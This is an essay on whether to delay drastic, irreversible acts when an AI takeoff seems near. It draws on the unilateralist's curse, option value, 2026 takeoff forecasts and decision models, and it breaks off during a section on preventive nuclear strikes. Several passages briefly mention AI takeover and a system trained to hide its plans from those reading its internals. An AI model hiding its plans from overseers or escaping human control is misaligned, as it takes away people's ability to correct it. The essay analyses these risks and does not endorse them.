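# The value of waiting when AI takeoff seems imminent

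## The unilateralist's curse and the value of waiting

The value of waiting is what a person gains by delaying an irreversible choice. While waiting, the person can learn new facts and find out what others think of the plan. The usual advice to someone who could take a drastic, irreversible step is therefore to wait and consult others. Philosophers have defended this advice with an argument about groups, called the "unilateralist's curse", and economists with an argument about time, called option value.

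The advice to wait is harder to accept when an AI takeoff seems near. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it; a fast takeoff lasts months or less. Most forecasters expect it to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Someone who expects a takeoff soon, and thinks human decisions will matter little afterwards, may conclude that waiting forfeits the only chance to act. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the benefits of waiting.

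### How the curse works

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) begin *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences, but it could also give someone a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are common knowledge. The paper also describes a member of a sports team who gives away a surprise party, and a case in which any of twenty advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen nations decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the aerosols, and the temperature falls by almost a degree.

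Things can go wrong in these stories even when every actor means well. Each actor wants the act to happen only if it is good for everyone, but each relies on a private estimate of its value that contains some error, and any one of them can go ahead without the rest. The act therefore happens if the highest estimate is favourable, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be above the true value. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value.

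The model is short. Let V* be the true value of the act, and let each of N actors observe V* plus an independent error with cumulative distribution function F. If the act is harmful (V* below zero), a given actor wrongly judges it good with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the act is really worth −1, a single actor goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty, as in the aerosol story. The risk rises because more actors could make the mistake, even though each is no more reckless than before.

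The same arithmetic applies when any one member of a group can block something, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. So a person who sabotages a project that everyone else wants has the same reason for self-doubt as one who launches a project that nobody else wants.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the judgment of others who could have acted, instead of acting alone on their own estimate. People acting for the common good should lower their likelihood of acting alone to a level expected, in advance, to remove the excess of unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

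The obvious remedy is deliberation, in which the actors share their data and reasoning and hope to agree. This takes time and may not produce agreement, and in the virus case, sharing the information is itself dangerous.

Another remedy is for each actor to set a higher threshold for acting. The idea comes from auctions, where a sensible bidder asks what the item is worth if everyone else bid less. An actor can likewise ask what the act is worth if everyone else who could do it has considered it and held back. In the worked example of Bostrom and colleagues, the true value and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution. A sole actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. At these higher thresholds, the assumption that everyone else held back exactly offsets the actor's own favourable estimate, so the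 act's expected value is zero.

Another approach is deference, or "comply in action, defy in thought". People keep their own opinions but act on a decision reached through existing law, a majority vote, or even an arbitrary rule such as letting the tallest person decide. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. When a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if a majority of those able to act would probably approve.

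These remedies differ widely in consultation time, meaning how long it takes to obtain and use other people's judgment. Asilomar took more than half a year, longer than some fast takeoffs would last. Raising one's own threshold, or imagining a vote, takes an afternoon. Both are crude because the actor has to guess how many others could act and what they believe, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can carry out the full calculation in practice. But a person with a week to decide can still do them badly, which is better than not doing them at all. Lack of time is therefore a much better excuse for skipping a conference than for ignoring what it would probably have concluded.

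### Whether history supports the principle

The principle of conformity does not do well when one "backtests" it, as its proponents admit. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his peers with the same clearance presumably thought that leaking was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. A wider electorate might have voted the other way, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should get a vote. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conceded more openly that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called "embarrassing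 for our argumentation".

They offer two possible explanations. The first is that the mavericks were lucky. Thousands of separate acts of defiance may amount to a single bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well, in which case the principle is still good advice for the next decision. The second is that people in the past were far too deferential, and the curse pushed them back towards the right amount of independence. If so, removing the curse while the deference remains could make things worse, which they compare to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

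The second explanation probably applies to some kinds of drastic action over AI more than others. Anyone tempted to commit a crime already faces strong inhibitions from the law and the people around them. But a company deciding whether to train or release a powerful system is under pressure to go ahead from most of its customers, investors and rivals. It is hard to argue that such a company defers too much and that the curse usefully corrects this.

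An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds its case on this concession. It argues that conformity, tribal loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back. A general principle of conformity would hold them back further, so those who want someone not to act should argue from specific harms. The essay's heroes are Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman.

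The list is good, but everyone remembers the people on it because they turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues warn about this and offer a counterexample, Thomas Austin, the grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Petrov is also an odd fit for the list. He was the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be a false alarm and declined to pass it on as a real attack. He did act on his own judgment, but he used it to avoid setting off something irreversible while the evidence was poor. The essay also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, arguing that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone play a minor part. Several readers replied that the exception is growing, because newer technologies let a few people cause global and permanent effects.

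Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a better explanation of the historical record, which is that institutions catch many of the errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on to the next stage, even if other researchers would have dropped it, because the later stages exist to find side effects. An entrepreneur with a bad idea mostly loses money. On this account, unilateral action has a good record because somebody else could usually stop it or repair the damage. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for unlikely but extreme harms, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three descriptions. If he is right, the backtest is very weak evidence about an act that no later stage can correct.

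### Option value

Option value is what one gains by keeping a choice open until more is known, compared with committing now. It exists even when only one person could act, whereas the unilateralist's curse depends on the number of people who could.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a planner who must decide whether to develop a wild area. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves the choice open, and the planner will later know more about what each is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who does not mind risk should count the loss of that later choice against developing now. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. A planner who treats every uncertain quantity as if it were certain to equal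 its average will take irreversible steps too readily.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, gives the standard business example of this point. A factory costs $1,600 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $600 on average, so by the ordinary test the firm should build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the plan is worth $773 on average. The firm gives up a year's sales but avoids having built a factory if the price falls. An irreversible choice therefore has to be better than keeping the option open, not just better than doing nothing.

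The bar is higher only if the information will arrive and could change the decision, and if the opportunity will still be there next year. A firm that would build at either price gains nothing by waiting. Dixit and Pindyck note that a firm may have to invest early to forestall a competitor. In their example, a 23% chance of losing the market during the year would be enough to make building now the better choice.

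A takeoff changes the problem because this last condition may not hold. In Arrow and Fisher's case, the planner who preserves the wild area can always develop it later. Someone who waits while an AI takeoff begins may find that waiting was as permanent as acting would have been. The theory supports whichever course leaves more choices open, whether that is acting or waiting. When both courses close some off, one has to work out which closes more.

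### The argument for acting now, alone

The steps below set out the case against waiting. In them, "window" means the period in which an act can still have its intended effect.

1. A fast takeoff will probably begin soon, and it will close the window.
2. Obtaining and using other people's judgment would take longer than the window is likely to stay open.
3. Whatever others could add is worth less than the chance that waiting would throw away.
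4. Missing the window would cost far more than acting by mistake.
5. No smaller or reversible step would do the job or hold the window open.
6. Therefore: act now, alone.

If all five premises are true, it is hard to see a reason to wait. Public debate concentrates on the first premise, but a person could be right about the takeoff and still be wrong to act alone, because a phone call would have settled the matter or because the act would not have worked.

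The premises are also estimates, each with its own error, made by the same person who weighs them, so the unilateralist's curse applies to them. Suppose several people could each take the same drastic step, and each is watching for the moment when it becomes urgent. The first to act will tend to be the one with the most alarming estimate of how soon the window closes. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the highest of five estimates of urgency is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of twenty about 1.9. We should therefore expect the person who is most wrong about the time left to be convinced that there is no time to consult others. Correcting for the curse includes correcting one's estimate of urgency.

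The argument for acting before the window closes is strongest for someone with no peers. With N equal to 1, the curse disappears and option value is the only remaining reason to wait. The head of a company with a long lead may be close to that position. Someone whose plan requires only a website or a weapon is far from it, because many others could have done the same and have not.

### Who now expects a takeoff soon

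In November 2026 the first premise gained some well-informed supporters, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

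The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

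The figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the first explanation is right, part of the 1.9 reflects a low starting point. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the index could understate future improvement if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times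 during the work and has little confidence in the finding.

Outsiders cannot settle much of this, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. That reason may well be a good one, but it is also the difficulty that Bostrom and colleagues foresaw for deliberation, since the facts people would need to pool may be dangerous to share. Anyone outside the company who treats the first premise as established is relying on METR's judgment of evidence they have not seen themselves.

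METR measured a rate of progress, and turning that rate into a date requires a further model. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, supplied such a model within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

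This was a large change from less than three months earlier, when the group's most aggressive model-based forecast put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. The new estimates also span more than a year. The simple extrapolations run from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while the group's main model, when fitted to METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.

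The same group had spent most of the year reporting that reality lagged behind its scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, and in July the group raised this estimate to about 75%. Meanwhile, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. For someone deciding whether to do something irreversible, the window may be closing faster than careful people thought in the summer, but the record also shows that three months can bring enough information to move a forecast by more than a year. A short wait,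 if circumstances allow one, is worth most when new information can change forecasts that much.

Paul Christiano expressed similar alarm in his Hinton Lectures in November. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but was speaking for himself. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. A takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them, is one possible result of a takeoff. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the odds of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He adds that such numbers are subjective opinions with no quantitative model behind them.

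Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Christiano wants shared safety standards and coordination between countries, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. Neither concludes that anyone should act now and alone, though whether one company should stop by itself is a separate dispute. The people who hold the first premise most firmly use it to argue for faster collective action, so they evidently think there is still time for some.

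Earlier in 2026, some forecasts were slower even inside the AI Futures Project. When he and Kokotajlo graded their scenario in February, Eli Lifland's median date for fully automated coding was in the early 2030s, and he expected superintelligence to follow about two years later. That forecast would have left ample time to consult, both before and during the takeoff. He has since moved his median to 2027, in line with the rest of the group, so others now have to make the case for a slower course.

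Ramez Naam wrote *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* after METR's findings came out, and he is still unconvinced that superintelligence is imminent. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, whereas real work is messy. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's earlier charts would predict. He uses little if any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both findings may be correct.

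Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, takes a position between the camps. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but thinks it is a mistake to give superintelligence that year no real chance. In his view, a plan is not good if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. An irreversible act that only an imminent takeoff could justify has the second flaw, because if takeoff comes in 2032 instead, the act will have done permanent damage without justification.

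## A worked decision: consult first or act now

Suppose a researcher has found a way to read an AI system's plans from its internal workings. If she publishes it, developers could supervise their systems better, but someone might use it to train a system that hides its plans. She cannot undo publication. She thinks the method will help only if developers adopt it before a takeoff begins, and she does not know when that will be. Her colleagues would need a month to test the method and advise her. She has to decide whether to publish today or consult them first.

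Let p be the probability that publishing is good, G the gain if it is good, and L the loss if it is bad. Both G and L compare publishing with never publishing at all. On average, publishing today is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

If she consults first, the window may close in the meantime. The closing rate is the chance per unit of time that this happens, and statisticians call it the hazard. If the rate is constant, the window survives a consultation of length t with probability

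S = exp(−closing rate × t)

and the average time until it closes is one divided by the rate. Suppose for now that her colleagues always get the answer right. She will then publish only if the method is good and the window is still open, so consulting is worth S × pG. It is the better choice if this exceeds the value of publishing today, which is the same as saying that

(1 − S) × pG < (1 − p)L

The left side is the good she expects to lose because the window might close while she waits. The right side is the harm she expects to do by publishing without asking.

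### The basic case

Let p be 0.6, and let G and L both equal 1. Publishing today is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Consulting is worth 0.6 × S, so it is the better choice whenever S is above one third. She should ask her colleagues even if there is a 60% chance that the window will close before they reply.

Consulting for a month is therefore worthwhile unless the window lasts less than about 28 days on average. If she expects the window to last 12 months on average, S is 0.92 and consulting is worth 0.55, nearly three times as much as publishing today.

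*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), a paper on sequences of decisions in which some options expire, offers a way to split this result into an information gain and a delay cost. The information gain is the benefit of choosing after the new information arrives, compared with choosing now and carrying out the choice later. The delay cost is the loss from carrying out the same choice later rather than now. With a 12-month window, the researcher's information gain is 0.37 and her delay cost is less than 0.02. Her delay cost is small because someone who is unsure about a plan has little to lose by delaying it. Publishing without advice is worth only 0.2, and a month's wait puts just 8% of that at risk.

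Higher stakes change this. If the researcher believes that a takeoff without her method will probably go very badly, so that G is ten times L, she should consult first only if the chance of the window closing in the meantime is below 7%. The table shows how many months, on average, the window must stay open for a one-month consultation with a perfect verdict to be better than acting now.

| Probability that the act is good | Gain equals loss | Gain is twice the loss | Gain is ten times the loss |
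|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 29.5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 17.5 | 89.5 |

Someone who is 90% sure of a plan with ten times more upside than downside should spend a month consulting only if the window will last more than seven years on average. This favours acting early, but only the ratio of window length to consultation time matters. A one-day consultation is therefore worthwhile if the window averages more than about 90 days, and a one-hour phone call if it averages more than about four days. When the stakes are high, a person should first look for a quicker way to consult.

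The ten-to-one ratio also needs checking. Anyone who thinks the world is lost without the act will set L close to zero, because there seems to be little left to damage. If they overestimate the danger, there is much more to damage than they think, so they can set L too low and G too high. Both errors favor acting now.

A constant closing rate suits an event that could come at any time. If the window will close on a known date, the researcher loses nothing by consulting until just before it. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) analyses a wide range of deadlines between these extremes. In its model, an observer watches noisy evidence about whether a reward is good or bad and can claim it only before it disappears. In the numerical examples with exponential closing and a final cut-off, the confidence needed to claim the reward rises for most of the period, then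 drops steeply near the end. Apart from some degenerate cases, the observer never gains by rejecting the reward for good before the cut-off.

Campbell and colleagues also compare different stakes. A smaller possible loss makes it right to act on less evidence. Raising the prize from 1 to 5 while the possible loss stays at 1 does not always do so, because a larger prize also stands out more clearly from the noise in their model, and the observer learns more from watching a little longer. High stakes are therefore a weaker reason to act quickly if they also make the truth easier to discover.

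### Imperfect advice

Real advisers make mistakes, so suppose the researcher's colleagues are right 80% of the time, whether the method is good or bad. If she starts at 60% and follows their advice, she publishes a good method with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Consulting is then worth 0.4 × S, which beats publishing today if S is above 0.5. If consulting takes one month, the window must last at least 44 days on average to meet that condition. With a 12-month window, consulting is worth 0.37, compared with 0.2 for publishing today.

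Now suppose she is 90% sure that publishing is good. Publishing today is worth 0.8, while following her colleagues' advice would be worth 0.7 even if the window were certain to stay open. If they advised against publishing, her confidence would fall only to 69%, and she would still want to publish. Their advice couldn't change her decision, so asking for it looks useless.

She would see no reason to ask even if she had ten years to decide. Consulting looks useless to her because she is confident, even if she sincerely says there is no time for it. When gains and losses are equal, advice can change her decision only if the adviser's reliability is higher than her confidence. If the gain is ten times the loss and she is 90% sure, the adviser would have to be right about 99% of the time to change her decision.

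Her confidence may be too high, however, because the people most eager to act tend to be those who most overestimate the benefits of acting. Asking two colleagues separately gives her some protection. If both are 80% reliable and both object, her confidence should fall from 90% to 36%. Suppose she takes a week to ask them and holds back only if both say no. With a 12-month window, this is worth 0.81, slightly more than the 0.80 for publishing at once. If people who feel as sure as she does are right only 60% of the time, consulting is worth 0.42, about twice the 0.20 for publishing at once. These figures assume that the colleagues judge independently; if they share prior beliefs, their agreement is weaker evidence.

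The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of a rational person's choice. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list conditions under which this guarantee fails. The evidence may not be free, and here gathering it risks letting the window close. Other people may also react to the inquiry, which matters here if one of the researcher's colleagues might block publication after hearing about it. In the basic case, with a perfect verdict and a 12-month window, she should still consult if there were a 60% chance that somebody would block a good publication. If somebody blocked a bad one, the consultation would have prevented a mistake.

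She also need not fix the length of the consultation in advance. The closest published version of her problem is in work by Ekström and Wang (2022), in *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, who consider a company testing a job candidate. The candidate may be good or bad, and may accept another offer at any moment. Hiring a good candidate brings a benefit d, and hiring a bad one costs c. The company should keep testing until the odds that the candidate is good reach

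b = (c/d) × γ/(γ − 1)

Here γ is a number above 1. If good and bad candidates leave at the same rate and the company does not discount the future, γ is the positive solution of

(ω²/2) × γ(γ − 1) = closing rate

where ω measures how clearly the tests separate good candidates from bad ones. Informative tests and a slow closing rate bring γ close to 1, and the company should then demand high odds before it hires.

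The researcher can use the same formula. Suppose gains equal losses, and her colleagues' tests would give an 80% reliable answer after a month. She should publish at 95% confidence if the window lasts 12 months on average, at 76% if it lasts one month, and at 55% if it lasts one day. If she starts at 60% with a 12-month window, this policy is worth 0.49, compared with 0.37 for waiting exactly a month and then acting on the answer. The policy is worth more because she can stop early when the tests go well and continue when they are unclear.

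### Overestimating the urgency

The researcher has to estimate the closing rate. If several people could publish the same method, the unilateralist's curse applies to that estimate too, and the resulting error can be large.

Suppose ten people independently estimate the rate at which a window is closing, and the logarithm of each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the estimates will then be within a factor of 2.7 of the truth. The largest of ten such errors is about 1.54 on average, and exp(1.54) is 4.7, so the most alarmed of the ten typically overstates the closing rate by a factor of 4.7. If the window will last 12 months on average, that person expects it to last about 2.6 months. The factor is 3.2 for a group of five and 6.5 for a group of twenty.

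In the basic case, the most alarmed person would still correctly choose to consult first. Even with an apparent window of 2.6 months, a month's consultation with a perfect verdict is worth 0.41, twice the value of publishing today. The error would change the decision only if the true average window were between about 0.9 and 4.2 months. But the error is far more harmful when the gain is much larger than the loss. If the gain is ten times the loss and p is 0.6, the most alarmed of ten people will typically skip a one-month consultation even when the true average window is five years.

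Joseph Rotblat's story, which Bostrom and colleagues tell, shows how such an error can arise. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could work this out too, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak, but he had acted on that estimate while other scientists who may have noticed the same thing kept quiet.

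Someone who feels compelled to act can ask what the closing rate probably is, given that nobody else has felt compelled yet. Dividing her own estimate by 4.7 makes sense if she is clearly the most alarmed of ten people, but it overcorrects if she is somewhere in the middle or if the ten rely on the same evidence. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the most alarmed person's own error inflates the rate about three times instead of 4.7. Correcting for her own error leaves the shared error in place, and comparing estimates within the group will not reveal it. After METR's findings in November 2026, many people revised their forecasts because of one assessment, so they agree about the urgency partly because they trust METR.

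### Uncertain closing rates

The researcher may not have a single closing rate in mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that a takeoff is almost upon her, with a closing rate of 2 a month, which means two weeks on average. She gives a 75% chance to a rate of 1/24 a month, or two years on average. To find the risk of waiting a month, she should work out the chance of closing under each rate and then average the results:

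0.25 × (1 − exp(−2)) + 0.75 × (1 − exp(−1/24)) = 0.25

Calculating the risk separately for each rate and then averaging the results gives the true figure of 25%. Averaging the rates first gives a mean of 0.53 a month and a risk of 41%, which is much too high. Averaging the two closing times instead gives about 18 months and a risk of only 5%.

Using either the mean rate or the mean closing time can lead to the wrong decision. Let p be 0.6 and L be 1, and suppose her colleagues' verdict is perfect. If G is 2, she can accept a risk of up to 33%, so she should consult, but if she used the mean rate she would publish at once. If G is 5, she can accept only 13%, so she should publish at once, but if she used the mean closing time she would consult. Whenever the rate is uncertain, using its mean exaggerates the risk, because the highest rates dominate the average even though a window can close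 only once. Using the mean closing time usually understates the risk, because the longest times dominate that average.

Most of the risk also comes early. If the window is still open after a month, the chance that the fast rate was correct falls from 25% to under 5%, and the risk for the following month is about 8%. Ekström and Wang build the same kind of inference into their hiring problem, where the company learns from the candidate still being available. So someone who expected a takeoff within weeks, but has seen months pass without one, should usually become more willing to consult rather than conclude that the takeoff must be overdue.

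The same figures are a reason to get the quickest advice first. Waiting a day carries a risk of less than 2%, a week about 10% and a month 25%. The researcher can phone one colleague today and decide afterwards whether a full test is worth the extra risk.

### Other people's silence

If other people could have published the method but have not, that is some evidence against publishing it. How strong that evidence is depends on why they held back.

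Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and fifteen people judge it independently, each with a 75% chance of being right. One of them judges it good, so she is 75% sure. Her choice makes a difference only if none of the others acts, so she should ask what she would believe in that case. If people always act when they judge an act good, everyone who has held back must have judged it bad. Two such people are enough to lower her confidence from 75% to 25%.

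But the others can reason in the same way. If they all hold back because someone else might know better, she can't infer their views from their inaction and has only her own judgment. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer solved a similar problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Applied here, their solution is for each person who favours the act to go ahead only some of the time. With fifteen people and equal gains and losses, the right probability is about 15%. If all fourteen others then hold back, their inaction counts as much as one contrary opinion and lowers her confidence from 75% to 50%.

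A group that reasons this way does better than one whose members follow their own judgment, but it still does badly. If all fifteen follow their own judgment, at least one carries out a bad act 99% of the time. The more cautious strategy cuts this to 43%, but the group also misses a good act 18% of the time. Its overall error rate is then about 30%, worse than the 25% of a single person deciding alone. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so asking people what they think is far better than guessing it from their inaction.

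The others may also be waiting to see who moves first. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies investors who can each invest now or wait and watch the others. An investor's return does not depend on whether the others invest, but each investment reveals that someone had private reasons for optimism, so everyone would like someone else to go first.

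According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, which share the paper's title, *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, an investor should invest immediately if the profit expected today is at least as high as the discounted profit from waiting one period and learning everything the others know. With S in place of the discount factor, this is the researcher's condition for publishing without asking. When the condition does not hold but investing still looks profitable, each investor waits with some probability. In equilibrium, the loss from delay offsets everything they could have gained by watching each other.

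Chamley and Gale show that adding more players only increases the number who delay. We may therefore learn little more from the inaction of a hundred people who are watching one another than from that of ten. As the number of players grows very large, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. If investors react to each other very quickly, the game ends early and investment collapses through herding. According to the lecture notes, when the group is large and patient, people almost never make a bad investment but sometimes all fail to make a good one.

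The advocate of acting now can fairly cite this last result, since cautious people may watch each other until a real opportunity has gone. Publication makes the problem worse in one respect, because investors can watch a few others go first, while the first person to publish settles the matter for everyone. Asking the others directly is the remedy for both waiting too long and acting too soon.

An option that is still open can be a bad sign for another reason. In Ekström and Wang's model, good candidates can leave sooner than bad ones, because rivals may move first. Suppose good candidates stay available for three months on average and bad ones for twelve. A candidate who had a 60% chance of being good at the start, and who is still available after three months with no other news, now has only a 41% chance. The researcher should draw this inference only if someone else would probably have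 published a good method by now. A takeoff would close the window on good and bad methods alike, so she can't infer which kind she has from the fact that it hasn't begun.

Before she treats other people's inaction as a decision not to publish, she needs to know how many of them have the method, how long they have had it, and whether they have thought about publishing. Their silence means very little if they found it yesterday. But if twenty of them have had it for a year and discussed it among themselves, she should want to know what they concluded before doing anything.

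### When acting at once is right

Acting at once is right only if the act is worth doing on an estimate of p corrected for the actor's likely overconfidence and for others' decisions not to act. If pG − (1 − p)L is negative with this corrected p, a closing window is no reason to act, however fast it is closing.

There must also be no smaller step that does better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), an investor's analysis of how firms should adopt AI, compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. A pilot beats waiting only if the abilities the firm gains are worth more than the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future technology raises the value of both pilots and waiting, or at least doesn't lower it, while the value of deploying immediately stays the same if average progress does. Tewari leaves out competition and assumes that the firm can still deploy later, so these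 results don't carry over directly to a closing window. A small step may be worth more there, because it can also keep the window open longer. Suppose the researcher's window lasts two months on average and her colleagues' verdict is always right, so that a month's consultation is worth 0.36. If showing the method privately to two developers would extend the average to four months, consulting would be worth 0.47. She should take that step first if its downsides reduce the value by less than about 0.10.

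When the act is worth doing and no smaller step is better, she should act at once if either no advice available in time could change her decision, even after she allows for overconfidence, or the window is too likely to close while she consults. If the advice would be perfectly reliable, the chance of closing is too high when it exceeds (1 − p)L/(pG). With less reliable advice, a smaller chance is enough. To estimate this chance, she should assume the shortest consultation that could change her mind, correct her estimate of the closing rate for selection effects, and average over the rates she thinks possible.

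People meet these conditions fairly often in everyday life. Someone who smells gas in a block of flats should get everyone out without consulting anyone first, because a false alarm does little harm and an explosion may be minutes away. Drastic, irreversible acts rarely meet them, because L is large. If the gain equals the loss and p is 0.6, an hour's phone call that would settle the question is worth making unless the window will last less than about 55 minutes on average. If p is 0.9 and the gain is ten times the loss, the call is worth making only if the window will last more than about four days on average. But few calls could settle the question for someone that confident, because the adviser would have to be right 99% of the time. She may be right to act without calling anyone, but only if her confidence and her view of the stakes are both sound.

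## Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced the researcher's choice on a far larger scale when a rival seemed likely to build a nuclear weapon. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have, while a preemptive attack is meant to forestall an attack the rival is about to launch. The danger is more distant in the preventive case, but the chance to avert it may disappear long before the danger arrives.

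The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, and lists many cases in which leaders considered attacking but held back. Leaders have reached different decisions. The United States left the Soviet programme alone, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and the United States came close to bombing North Korea but signed an agreement with it instead.

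### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Some Americans wanted to fight the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

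The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser on nuclear weapons, was blunter. Clay Blair, in a 1957 obituary for *Life* magazine, quoted him as asking people who wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow why they shouldn't do it today. The quotation is second-hand, but von Neumann told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was much more militaristic than most people.

A short inequality captures the case for striking early. Let q be the chance of a nuclear war if the United States waits, and r the chance that one comes later even if it strikes now. Let E be the harm done by the early war and W the harm done by a later one. Striking early does less harm on average if

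q − r > E/W

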